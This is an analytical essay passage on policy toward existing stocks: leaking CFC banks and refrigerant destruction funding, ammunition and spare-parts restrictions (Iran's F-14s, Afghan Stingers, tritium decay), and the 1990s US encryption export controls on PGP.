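The owner of a refrigerator mostly wants cold food, unlike a collector who wants a particular machine gun. When the refrigerator wears out, a new one without CFCs works as well or better. Manufacturers first switched largely to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and later to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. Owners could therefore replace their equipment on their usual schedule.

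Recycled refrigerant kept old machines running until then. An owner could also pay for a retrofit, in which a technician replaces the CFC with a permitted refrigerant and changes any incompatible parts. Taxes can speed up these decisions by making refills more expensive. Denmark and Norway have taxed refrigerants based on their effect on the climate, according to *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks* (Mercado and Brack, 2026), written for the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group.

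Stavins showed that strict rules for new machines can make old ones worth keeping for longer. CFC controls partly avoided this problem because they also made old machines more expensive to run. As new CFCs became scarce, refills cost more, while buyers of new equipment could get a good substitute. An old AI model may similarly lose users to a better one, but its files, unlike a machine's refrigerant, do not need replenishing.

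Rising emissions of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs, partly offset the benefit of falling CFC emissions, and HFCs, another substitute, are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to cut HFC consumption by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The amendment again leaves existing equipment in use, so HFC banks are now growing as CFC banks shrink.

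### How a bank empties

Once production has stopped, the emissions from a bank follow a simple rule:

yearly emissions = release fraction × bank

Suppose a bank holds one million tonnes and releases 5% a year. It emits 50,000 tonnes in the first year and 47,500 in the second, because less is left to leak. The half-life formula used for guns gives a half-life of about 13.5 years, by which time yearly emissions have also halved. About 8% of the bank remains after 50 years.

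The release fraction depends mostly on what holds the gas. A spray can made with CFC-11 releases half its gas in the year of manufacture and the rest the next year. Closed-cell foam, which traps gas in tiny sealed bubbles, releases an estimated 3.66% a year. At that rate, half remains after 18.6 years and about 15% after 50. A refrigerator's cooling circuit has joints that can leak and needs occasional servicing, and the whole charge may escape when the refrigerator is scrapped. Foam in a wall can stay there as long as the building stands.

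The difference is larger in practice than these rates suggest. Most of the CFC left in foam is CFC-11, while almost all of the CFC left in cooling systems is CFC-12. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (2021) gives these estimates of average yearly emissions from each bank:

| Chemical | Main remaining bank | 2002–2012 | 2014–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
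| CFC-11 | Foam | 66,200 tonnes | 54,400 tonnes | −18% |
| CFC-12 | Cooling equipment | 92,300 tonnes | 42,700 tonnes | −54% |

The midpoints of the two periods are eight years apart. If each bank kept shrinking at the pace it did between them, emissions would halve in about seven years for CFC-12 and 28 years for CFC-11. The margins of error are wide, especially for CFC-12, but waiting evidently reduces emissions from refrigerators much faster than emissions from insulation.

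### How much is left

Researchers have traditionally estimated banks in two ways. One, the top-down method, subtracts total emissions to date from total production. The bank is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change the estimate substantially. For example, if factories made 10 million tonnes and 9 million escaped, the bank is 1 million tonnes. If production was actually 5% higher, the bank is 1.5 million tonnes, which is 50% larger.

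The method's estimate also depends on how long CFCs last in the air. If they last longer, lower emissions can explain the measured concentration, so more gas must still be in equipment. For CFC-11, a lifetime of 45 years implies that the bank ran out by 2010, whereas an average lifetime of about 63 years leaves close to a million tonnes. The bottom-up method counts foams, refrigerators and other products and applies a leak rate to each, but it relies on complete industry records.

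*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, the 2020 study led by Megan Lickley at MIT, combined the two methods. Lickley and her colleagues drew a million sets of plausible values for production and leakage and calculated the emissions each set would have caused. They gave more weight to the sets whose emissions best matched those inferred from air measurements between 1981 and 2016. They could therefore use the atmospheric data to correct the industry figures without treating either as exact.

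Lickley's team found that factories had probably made 13% more CFC-11 since 1955 than earlier assessments assumed. The banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 came to about 2.1 million tonnes, according to Chu. This was somewhat more than earlier bottom-up counts and far more than the top-down estimates of the early 2000s. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2018 had concluded that the CFC-12 bank was already empty, but the team thought a substantial amount probably remained.

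The team then calculated when ozone-destroying chlorine over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level:

| What happens to the banks | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| They keep leaking | 2080 |
| Countries destroy all of them in 2020 | 2074 |
| Countries had destroyed all of them in 2000 | 2067 |

The delay of about six years is the difference between the first two dates. If released, the remaining banks would also have the same warming effect as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both figures are upper limits on what a recovery programme could achieve, because nobody could collect every refrigerator and piece of foam. About four fifths of the CFCs due to leak from the two main banks between 2020 and 2100 are CFC-11, which is mostly in foam, so a programme that collected only refrigerant would miss most of the tonnage.

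The six-year difference is probably more reliable than the dates. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 for Antarctic recovery, based on the 2022 assessment. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists estimate recovery in the 2070s. The unusually large hole of 2026 does not change this outlook much, since the scientists attribute it partly to that year's strong polar winds.

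In 2021, Lickley and three of her co-authors estimated the lifetimes of three CFCs together instead of assuming them, and found that all three gases probably break down faster than scientists had thought. If so, more gas must be entering the air to explain the measurements. Faster breakdown also implies a smaller CFC-11 bank than the 2020 study found, so the figure of 2.1 million tonnes may be too high.

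### Smuggling and secret production

A production ban works only if it stops new supply. Industrial countries phased out CFCs before developing countries, which had until 2010. In the 1990s smugglers could therefore buy new CFCs where production was still lawful and sell them to owners of old air conditioners elsewhere. They could also pass off new gas as recycled, because the two are chemically the same. The title of a 1996 law review article by F. P. Landers, cited by Lickley's team, calls banned refrigerants "a hot commodity".

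The scale of this trade is hard to know because smugglers do not declare the gas honestly to customs. Some of it came from lawful production, so it did not necessarily add to the world total. But it gave owners in industrial countries cheap refills and less reason to replace their machines. Illegal trade remains a problem. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members discussed better licensing and other measures against it but could not agree on a decision. Confiscated gas can also stay in customs stores for a long time, and Mercado and Brack warn that it may leak there.

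Secret production is harder to hide, because the gas eventually reaches the air. If a CFC-11 molecule lasts 49 years on average, natural processes destroy about 2% of the gas in the atmosphere each year. Scientists can measure the concentration in two successive years, allow for this loss and calculate how much new gas must have entered:

emissions ∝ this year's concentration − what remains of last year's

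After 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell more slowly than it should have. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later Rigby and colleagues used atmospheric measurements to trace a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China. Chu reports that China then curbed the illegal production. UN-backed scientists found that the unexpected emissions, mostly from factories in north-eastern China, had declined significantly since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023).

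Eastern China may not have been the only source of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions. Rigby and colleagues found a rise there about half the size of the global rise, though both figures have wide margins of error. *Joint inference* puts unexpected CFC-11 emissions in 2014–2016 higher than the global rise, at 23,200 tonnes a year, because the banks were shrinking and should have been emitting less. According to the paper, it is unlikely but possible that eastern China accounted for all of these emissions. The paper also estimates unexplained CFC-12 emissions at 18,300 tonnes a year, although the range for that estimate just includes zero. Susan Solomon, a co-author, had said in 2020 that apart from the Chinese production, the emissions were "no mystery" and came from the banks.

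Lickley and her colleagues assumed that only about 20% of the illegally produced CFC-11 escaped at once and that products held the rest. On that assumption, the illegal production also added about 140,000 tonnes to the bank and delayed recovery by roughly another year, provided production stopped in 2019.

Lawful leaks make this kind of cheating harder to detect. Scientists can measure total emissions, but to estimate how much is illegal, they have to subtract an uncertain estimate of what the banks release. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* makes this point and calls the leaking banks "a major gap" in the treaty's strategy. Monitoring is also patchy. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South, but again reached no decision.

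The Protocol also exempts ozone-depleting substances that chemical companies make as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. At that rate, about 700 tonnes of CFC-113 would have escaped in 2014, but Lickley's team estimated emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the total delay to ozone recovery from feedstocks at about seven years, slightly more than the delay from the banks.

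### Who should pay for destroying the banks

The main argument in 2025 and 2026 has been about money. Mercado and Brack cite estimates that the world's banks, including HFCs, could cause as much warming as 13 to 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Leaks from these banks already account for almost 3% of yearly greenhouse gas emissions. Recovering and destroying 37,500 to 100,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year would cost an estimated $0.7 billion to $3 billion. That assumes crews recover 15% to 25% of the gas in discarded equipment, in line with recent experience.

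Destroying these gases would be a cheap way to limit climate change. It costs about $2.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for a typical CFC and about $16.67 for a typical HFC, compared with $50 to $100 per tonne for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. But Mercado and Brack warn that their estimate understates the difficulty in poorer countries, where technicians may lack training and small quantities of gas may be far from the nearest destruction plant.

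Some of these countries have turned to carbon credits. A company pays to destroy old refrigerant, receives credits for the emissions this prevents, and sells them to another company, which uses them to offset its own emissions. Mercado and Brack object that this at best leaves total emissions unchanged, and increases them if the seller claims credit for gas that would have stayed in its cylinder or been destroyed anyway. Payment can also encourage owners to stockpile gas, and project developers may take only the most valuable chemicals and leave the host country with the rest.

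Another risk is that if a country subtracts destroyed HFCs from its production figure under the treaty's accounting rules, somebody could sell credits for the destruction while a factory makes the same amount again. Mercado and Brack want to rule this out in the Paris Agreement's official carbon market and keep voluntary carbon markets out of refrigerant destruction altogether.

The case against credits is strong on climate grounds but weaker for ozone. The extra carbon dioxide a buyer emits may cancel the climate benefit of destroying a tonne of CFC, but the destroyed CFC still can't damage the ozone layer. Some buyers would also have emitted just as much without the credits. In a small country with leaking cylinders and no other source of money, a badly designed credit might still be better than nothing. It is a poor basis for a permanent system, though, because its funding depends on a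 market price and the work has to continue whatever that price is.

Mercado and Brack prefer public funds and charges on the industry. In Australia, importers pay a levy that finances the collection and destruction of old refrigerant. New Zealand uses money from its emissions trading scheme to pay technicians a bounty for returning it. Buyers could also pay a deposit on a new air conditioner and get it back when they dispose of the unit properly. A bounty works like a gun buyback, and if it exceeds the price of new gas, people can profit by buying gas to hand in. The risk is lower for CFCs, which nobody may lawfully make for refrigerators, than for HFCs, which factories still produce.

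Public money is getting scarcer. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The EIA estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The whole sum would cover only about a third of the lowest estimate of the cost of destroying banks, and most of it has to pay for phasing out HCFCs and HFCs. The fund is helping 127 countries list their unwanted chemicals and plan how to collect them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), but this help does not pay for destruction plants.

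### Was it right to leave the equipment alone?

Defenders of letting people keep existing equipment can point out that governments ended nearly all production without searching homes or compensating millions of owners, and that every country joined the treaty. A treaty that outlawed working refrigerators might have attracted fewer members, particularly among poorer countries that needed them to store food and medicine. Most of the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals since 2000 came from short-lived substances that disappeared quickly once production ended, so stopping new supply was the right first step.

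The harm from leaving the banks in place was still large. According to Lickley's team, destroying all of them in 2000 would have prevented emissions equivalent to 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the next two decades and brought ozone recovery forward by 13 years. Nobody could have destroyed them all, but a programme that prevented a fifth of those emissions would have saved 5 billion tonnes, compared with the 7 billion that the European Union pledged to save between 2019 and 2030. At $2.50 a tonne, the programme would have cost $12.5 billion, though foam would probably have cost more.

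Governments let people use their equipment until it wore out. They could also have required and paid for CFC recovery at that point, which would have limited leaks without confiscating refrigerators. Scrapyards and demolition sites are much easier to supervise than kitchens, and by then owners no longer want the equipment. Allowing continued use therefore seems to have been right, but failing to organise disposal was a serious mistake.

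Insulating foam would have been the hardest part of the existing CFC stock to deal with. Because it keeps buildings warm, removing it early could waste more energy than recovering the gas would justify. When a building is demolished, workers can carefully bury the foam instead of shredding it, so that soil microbes break down some of the CFC before it escapes.

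## Controlling the ammunition, parts and other supplies that old weapons need

A state that cannot collect a weapon can try to restrict the supplies the weapon needs to work. The owner keeps the gun, missile or aircraft but can use it only until those supplies run out. Refrigerators built for CFCs similarly became less worth keeping once refills were scarce and expensive.

Once owners have exhausted their own stores, a simple ratio limits how many items they can keep in use:

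items in use = yearly supply of the complement / yearly need per item

If smugglers bring in a million rounds a year and each rifle in use fires 100, that supply can keep only 10,000 rifles in use, however many more are in storage. But existing stocks of ammunition may take decades to run out, and owners may learn to get by with less or make their own.

### Ammunition

A cartridge holds a bullet, propellant and a primer that ignites the propellant. Heat and damp slowly spoil the propellant and primer, but cartridges kept cool and dry often still fire after several decades. Careful owners therefore lose little ammunition to decay, and a restriction on new supplies takes effect mostly as people shoot what they have.

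The looting in Albania gives an idea of how long that might take. In 2005, some 720 million looted rounds and 327,000 looted weapons were still missing. If none of that ammunition had been fired or burned, there would have been about 2,200 rounds for each missing weapon, or 22 years' supply at 100 rounds a year. The true figure is lower, and not every round fits every gun. Still, a ban on new ammunition would have had little effect in Albania for a long time.

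Gun users also differ in how much ammunition they need. A target shooter can fire more than 100 rounds in an afternoon, while a robber may fire none all year. A general shortage would therefore affect sport shooters long before most criminals. This is a good reason to regulate who buys ammunition rather than how much people can buy.

American federal law required dealers to record ammunition sales from 1968, but Congress dropped most of that requirement in 1986, in the same Act that closed the machine-gun registry. California began requiring background checks for ammunition buyers in July 2019. A check can stop a sale to someone barred from owning a gun, but a friend with a clean record can still buy for him. The check also doesn't affect cartridges he already has, which are themselves a legacy stock.

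Marking ammunition helps investigators more than it limits supply. Manufacturers usually stamp a code on the base of the cartridge case, which can lead investigators to the factory and sometimes to the government that ordered the batch. The code rarely identifies a single buyer, because one batch may supply thousands. Owners can also refill spent cases and cast lead bullets at home. Primers and modern propellant are harder to make safely, so a serious attempt to control ammunition would have to cover primers and propellant too.

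### Iran's American-built F-14s

Aircraft parts are easier to control than ammunition, particularly when hardly anyone else flies the aircraft. In the 1970s the United States sold Iran the F-14 Tomcat fighter. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), Iran received 79 of them, with spare parts for ten years. The 1979 revolution then brought a hostile government to power, and after Iranian students seized the American embassy that November, President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. No other country had bought the aircraft, so Iran could not get spares from another country's air force.

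The embargo worked best on the most specialised parts. *Iran's Air Force* (1984), a CIA assessment written during Iran's war with Iraq, describes F-14 parts as "almost impossible to obtain". Tyres and seats were the easiest to buy, and some electronics arrived through intermediaries at inflated prices. Airlines also flew Boeing 707s and 747s, so Iran bought parts for its military ones by re-registering them as civilian aircraft.

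Estimates of how many of Iran's F-14s could fly vary a good deal. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* gives higher figures for the 1980s than the CIA does. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* collects estimates for later years, including one by the Austrian aviation analyst Tom Cooper.

| Date | F-14s able to fly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| July 1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | CIA |
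| 1984 | 40 | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1990s and 2000s | about two dozen, fewer of them fully fit for combat | The Space Review |
| Early 2026 | about 10 | Cooper |

Combat explains little of the early decline, since the CIA counted only six F-14s lost by July 1984. The embargo may not explain all of it either. Air & Space Magazine attributes the decline to heavy flying and a shortage of qualified maintenance staff rather than of parts, and CIA figures give this view some support. Between 1980 and 1984, the share of F-14s that could fly fell from about 40% to 21%, while the share of F-5s, which were simpler and flown by many countries, fell from 60% to 25%. If rare parts had been the main problem, the F-5 should have done much better.

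Iran probably also lacked enough skilled technicians to maintain its aircraft. The Americans who had maintained them left after the revolution, and the new government purged officers it distrusted. By 1984 some 120 foreign technicians, many from the Philippines and South Korea, were doing or supervising the most difficult work. Some Iranian ground crew were also sabotaging aircraft, which the CIA attributed largely to their rivalry with the pilots.

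Iran kept some F-14s flying by taking parts from others. This works only until the scarcest part runs out. A grounded fighter with two good wings can't help an aircraft that needs a radar if its own radar has already been taken. By 1984 the stripped aircraft had almost no useful parts left.

Iran also tried to make its own parts, but the CIA reported little success with engine parts for the F-4, another American fighter. By 2007, according to StrategyPage's *Keeping the F-14 Parts From Iran* (2007), Iran could make about 20% of the F-14's parts, though outsiders could hardly check this figure. Iran fired almost all of the F-14's long-range Phoenix missiles during the war, so its engineers adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, to replace them. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public, says this drive for self-sufficiency also helped Iran develop ballistic missiles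 and drones. If he is right, the embargo that weakened Iran's old aircraft also contributed to a new threat.

### Smuggling and the shredder

The best source of F-14 parts for Iran was the US military. In 1985 American investigators arrested eight people over allegations that parts stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk had gone to Iran. Other buyers used the Pentagon's surplus sales. According to the Arms Control Association, a company called Multicore bought F-14 parts there in 2000. The authorities confiscated them for export violations and returned them to the surplus office, which sold the same parts in 2005 to another company, allegedly Iranian.

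The Pentagon then tightened its checks. *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found a clear improvement. Officials removed 1.3 million sensitive items from the disposal system between August 2006 and March 2007. But in February 2007 the surplus website sold about 1,400 items that could be used on F-14s, because nobody had properly updated the software that screened sales. Officials tried to get the items back, but some customers denied receiving them.

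The US Navy had retired its F-14s in 2006, so the Pentagon could go further and destroy the aircraft. A contractor shredded 23 of them in Arizona for about $900,000, or $39,000 each, according to CBS News' *Shredding F-14s To Keep Parts From Iran*. The Navy planned to destroy another 165 stored in the desert. Congress later banned the Pentagon from selling surplus F-14 parts. These measures harmed hardly any lawful users apart from museums, which now received empty airframes.

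Security experts quoted in HeraldNet's *F-14s torn apart to deny Iran parts* (2007) thought destroying the F-14s was more symbolic than practical, because Iran's ageing fighters could do little against modern ones. That seems a little harsh, since the shredding was cheap and removed the largest remaining source of donor aircraft. But it didn't end the smuggling. Stricker's *Two Arrested in Iranian Aircraft Parts Trafficking Scheme* describes an indictment alleging that two Californians sent or tried to send Iran more than $3 million worth of fighter parts and other equipment in 2009 and 2010.

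The enforcement effort was also large for such a small fleet. *Tomcat and Mouse* (Salisbury, 2017) found that Iranian attempts to buy parts for its American fighters accounted for a relatively large share of US export enforcement over nearly four decades. *US-Iranian National Charged for Attempting to Export Military Aircraft Parts to Iran* (The Aviationist, 2024) suggests that the crackdown had begun to have an effect, decades after the embargo started.

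If about 30 F-14s could fly in September 1980 and about 10 in early 2026, the working fleet shrank by some 2.4% a year, with a half-life of around 29 years. That is faster than attrition among American guns but still slow, and it includes combat losses and accidents. The embargo's larger effect was to keep most of the fleet grounded at any one time. Israeli air strikes may have destroyed the remaining aircraft. Israel released footage of five F-14s being destroyed in June 2025, and satellite images from March 2026 showed at least eight wrecks at Isfahan, although Cooper believes some of these were wooden decoys.

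### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan rebels Stingers, shoulder-fired heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles, to use against Soviet forces. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) puts the number at a thousand, of which about 500 remained when the Soviets left in 1989. RFE/RL quotes an editor at Jane's, a defence publisher, who discussed a figure of 2,000 but doubted that all of them had got past the middlemen in Pakistan.

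The CIA first tried to buy the missiles back. In July 1993 it asked for $55 million, more than five times the previous allocation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993). Other buyers were outbidding its agents by offering $100,000 or more a missile. At that price, the money would have bought at most 550 Stingers, about as many as StrategyPage thought were left.

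After American-led forces had entered Afghanistan, Dawn reported that 26 Stingers had been recovered and 200 were still missing. If 500 was the right starting point, Afghans had sold, fired or lost up to 300 by then. The price had risen from $65,000 in the early 1990s to $120,000, even though the missiles were past their shelf life. One dealer told the newspaper that his relatives had entered the business by buying Stinger spares to sell to American officials. The high price encouraged owners to hold out for more, but it did not lead to new missiles being made, because a Stinger, unlike a cheap home-made gun, was too difficult to copy for profit.

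The Stinger missile needs a battery unit that fits into the launcher. The unit provides electricity and cools the seeker so that it can detect an aircraft's heat. For this reason, StrategyPage (2002) dismissed the idea that Afghans could get a dead Stinger working again with ordinary batteries and a little tinkering. Jim O'Halloran, a Jane's editor, told RFE/RL that any Stingers left from the 1980s were probably too old and unreliable to use.

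But a missile with a dead battery may still work once the battery is replaced. The CIA reportedly fitted new batteries to Stingers it had bought back and found that some of the missiles still worked. The old missiles were therefore much less dangerous in the hands of a villager than in those of a government that could obtain or build the right battery. The number that had failed for other reasons is unknown.

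A small chance of success can still matter when one missile could bring down an airliner. Suppose each of the 200 missing Stingers had only a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Assuming that missiles fail independently probably makes this figure too high, because missiles of the same age with the same battery tend to fail together. But the figure helps explain why the US government kept paying for missiles that experts considered useless.

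Other shoulder-fired missiles may last longer. Derrin Smith, who worked for an American task force on such weapons, told Washington Monthly (2021) that even old Soviet SA-7s could be "quite reliable and deadly" if nobody had opened their packing cases. Governments should therefore be wary of relying on battery decay to disable the missiles still missing from Libya.

### Tritium and the shrinking warhead

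Nuclear weapons have a complement that decays at a precisely known rate. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, boosts the yield of a warhead and lets designers make it smaller. According to the US Department of Energy, it has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the fraction that disappears each year is

1 − (1/2)^(1/12.3) ≈ 5.5%

Technicians have to top up the tritium in each warhead from time to time because it decays. At four grams a warhead, an arsenal of 10,000 warheads contains 40 kilograms, and IEER, an American research institute, calculates that such an arsenal needs about 2.2 kilograms of new tritium a year to offset the decay.

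By the end of the 1980s the United States had closed its tritium-producing reactors because of safety problems and contamination. Some people saw this as a threat to the nuclear deterrent, while others saw an opportunity for Washington and Moscow to agree to stop producing tritium and cut their arsenals as it decayed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a project that examined this opportunity. An arsenal that began with just enough tritium would halve in 12.3 years, fall to a quarter in about 25 and to a tenth in about 41.

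The idea was attractive because neither side would have to disarm all at once, and both would know the timetable in advance. Plutonium and uranium last for thousands of years, so a ban on producing them freezes the material for existing weapons instead of reducing it. A later version of the idea, the tritium cut-off treaty, rests on the same reasoning. According to an article for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reductions under the treaty would happen "gradually, inexorably and without human intervention".

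The two governments never adopted the proposal, probably for several reasons. American strategic weapons were designed to use tritium, and the Department of Energy assumed that the country needed a reliable supply. Agreeing to halt production would have meant accepting a deadline for disarmament, whatever happened to relations with Moscow. A government that changed its mind could restart production only if it still had a suitable reactor.

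Ordinary arms reductions also made the idea less relevant, because the planned cuts were faster than tritium decay. GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993) refers to plans to cut the American stockpile by about 75% from its 1988 level, which would have taken until about 2013 at the pace of decay. The cuts also made the shortage less urgent, because tritium from retired warheads could supply the remaining ones. A country that scraps three quarters of its warheads at once and keeps all their tritium can wait two half-lives, or nearly 25 years, before it runs short. American planners therefore expected in 1998 to need new tritium by 2005 under one arms treaty, but not until 2011 under the lower limits of the next.

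Cheating would also have been a problem. According to VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, verifying a tritium cut-off is feasible but hard, since inspectors would have to look for tritium released into the environment and keep track of production. The quantities are small. IEER puts commercial demand at 400 grams a year, and a warhead with four grams loses about 0.22 grams a year, so diverting the whole commercial supply could maintain some 1,800 warheads. Civilian power reactors can also make tritium. Loy (2025) argues in *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals* that this would at least be more transparent than production in secret military plants.

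A tritium cut-off would not have abolished nuclear weapons, because a country can build warheads without tritium if it accepts heavier or less powerful ones. Weapons designers could have worked around the shortage with some loss of performance, as Iran's engineers did with the Hawk missile.

### When controlling a complement works

Restricting a supply that old weapons need works best if the supply gets used up or decays, few people can make it, nothing else can easily replace it, and the restriction doesn't affect most lawful users. The four cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

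| Complement | Used up or decays | Few can make it | Hard to replace | Few lawful users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | When fired; decays slowly | No | Partly, since owners can refill cases | No |
| F-14 parts | Yes, through wear | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after 2006 |
| Stinger batteries | Yes, even in storage | Yes | Yes, without a capable workshop | Yes |
| Tritium | Yes, 5.5% a year | Yes | Only in existing designs | Yes, apart from the armed states |

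Tritium control looks like one of the best candidates in the table, but it was the only one of these measures that nobody tried, because the countries that would have had to stop making tritium were the ones that owned the warheads. A halt would have required those governments to disarm themselves. The United States, by contrast, could deny Iran spare parts with little harm to itself, particularly once it had retired its own F-14s. Controlling supplies works only if someone other than the weapon's owner controls them, or if the owner wants to give the weapon up.

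Decay matters partly because it limits stockpiling. Owners who expect a restriction will stock up early, as machine-gun makers did before the 1986 deadline. They can buy 50 years' worth of cartridges and keep them dry. But a government that wants to supply a fixed number of warheads for 50 years without new tritium has to start with about 17 times the amount they need, because half of what remains decays with each half-life. Restricting supplies works poorly for large-capacity magazines, since a gun does not use them up and they last for years.

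Harm to lawful users often makes a restriction politically impossible, as with the many chemical-weapon precursors that ordinary industry needs. Chips for AI models raise a similar difficulty, and they pose a further problem because running a model does not use up the chip.

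## Encryption software already in public hands

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. People can copy the existing stock of programs, and because these run on ordinary computers, a government can't disable them by withholding parts or ammunition. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption when copies were already circulating worldwide. The controls slowed the spread of encryption in commercial products but did not remove the free programs from circulation. They also left weaknesses in lawful software that attackers could still exploit in 2015.

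### Why the government treated software as a weapon

For most of the 1990s strong encryption was on the US Munitions List alongside weapons, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. The export controls were meant to protect signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications. *Encryption's Bounty*, in The Ethical Spectacle, quotes a senior State Department official who warned that the spread of these products would help intelligence targets keep vital information from the United States.

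The fullest official review of the policy is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of lawyers, computer scientists and former intelligence officials. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce what they could intercept, but wanted to delay its spread. Licence applications also let the government see and influence what companies were developing.

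Officials mainly limited the length of the key. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The committee found no technical analysis behind that number and thought it was probably a political compromise.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit message in eight days. He used a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

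| Key length | Where it was used | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Easily exportable software from 1992 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | DES, the US government's standard cipher | about 2,750 years |
| 80 bits | The government's Clipper chip | about 46 billion years |
| 128 bits | PGP from 1992 and Netscape's domestic browser | about 10²⁵ years |

Special hardware soon made 56-bit keys too short as well. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

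### How PGP left the country

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an e-mail encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991. He feared that Congress would soon restrict encryption in the United States. In a later court declaration, Zimmermann said he had given PGP away so that it would spread widely and "inoculate the body politic".

In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) describes how PGP spread. One friend posted it to Peacenet, a network for political activists around the world. Another, Kelly Goen, uploaded it to American bulletin boards and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann thought the label would control where the posting went, but it was only advice, and Usenet computers passed the file on anyway. Volunteers in several countries then improved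 the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten languages. By January 1998, one group of servers offered PGP from 15 sites in Europe, Asia and Australia.

Customs officials took an interest soon after the second version appeared. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, prosecutors in San Jose convened a grand jury and subpoenaed Zimmermann's e-mail records, and he could speak to his former collaborators abroad only through their lawyers. The investigation lasted three years. On 11 January 1996 a prosecutor wrote to Zimmermann's lawyer that the government would not charge his client, and the lawyer published the letter the next day (Dubois (1996), in *News Release*).

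Prosecutors gave no reason for closing the case. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* records that they also warned people not to infer a change of policy. They may have doubted they could prove a deliberate export, since Zimmermann had always said he did not put the program on the internet himself. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed PGP from anybody's computer. Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular.

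Meanwhile, activists had found a legal way to export the program. In 1994 officials had ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that a disk with the same programs needed a licence. In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the program's human-readable instructions, as a $55 book. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt, but the book went on sale without an answer. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician in Bremen, reported that international booksellers were ignoring the uncertainty. He was scanning the book to rebuild the program in Germany.

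The company Zimmermann founded repeated this on a larger scale in 1997. Hoffman (2020), then a manager there, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that it printed the code for PGP 5.0 in a typeface that scanners could read easily. According to the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists took the 12 volumes, some 6,000 pages, to Norway. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) reports that about 80 volunteers corrected the scans and produced a working program. The export rules delayed the activists by a few months at most.

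### Bernstein and the right to publish code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent the State Department his source code and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition that needed an export licence.

Bernstein sued, arguing that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to export it amounted to requiring a licence to publish. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials can forbid speech before anyone has heard it. The government's best reply was that source code, unlike a scientific paper, also operates a machine, so a person can run an encryption program without understanding it.

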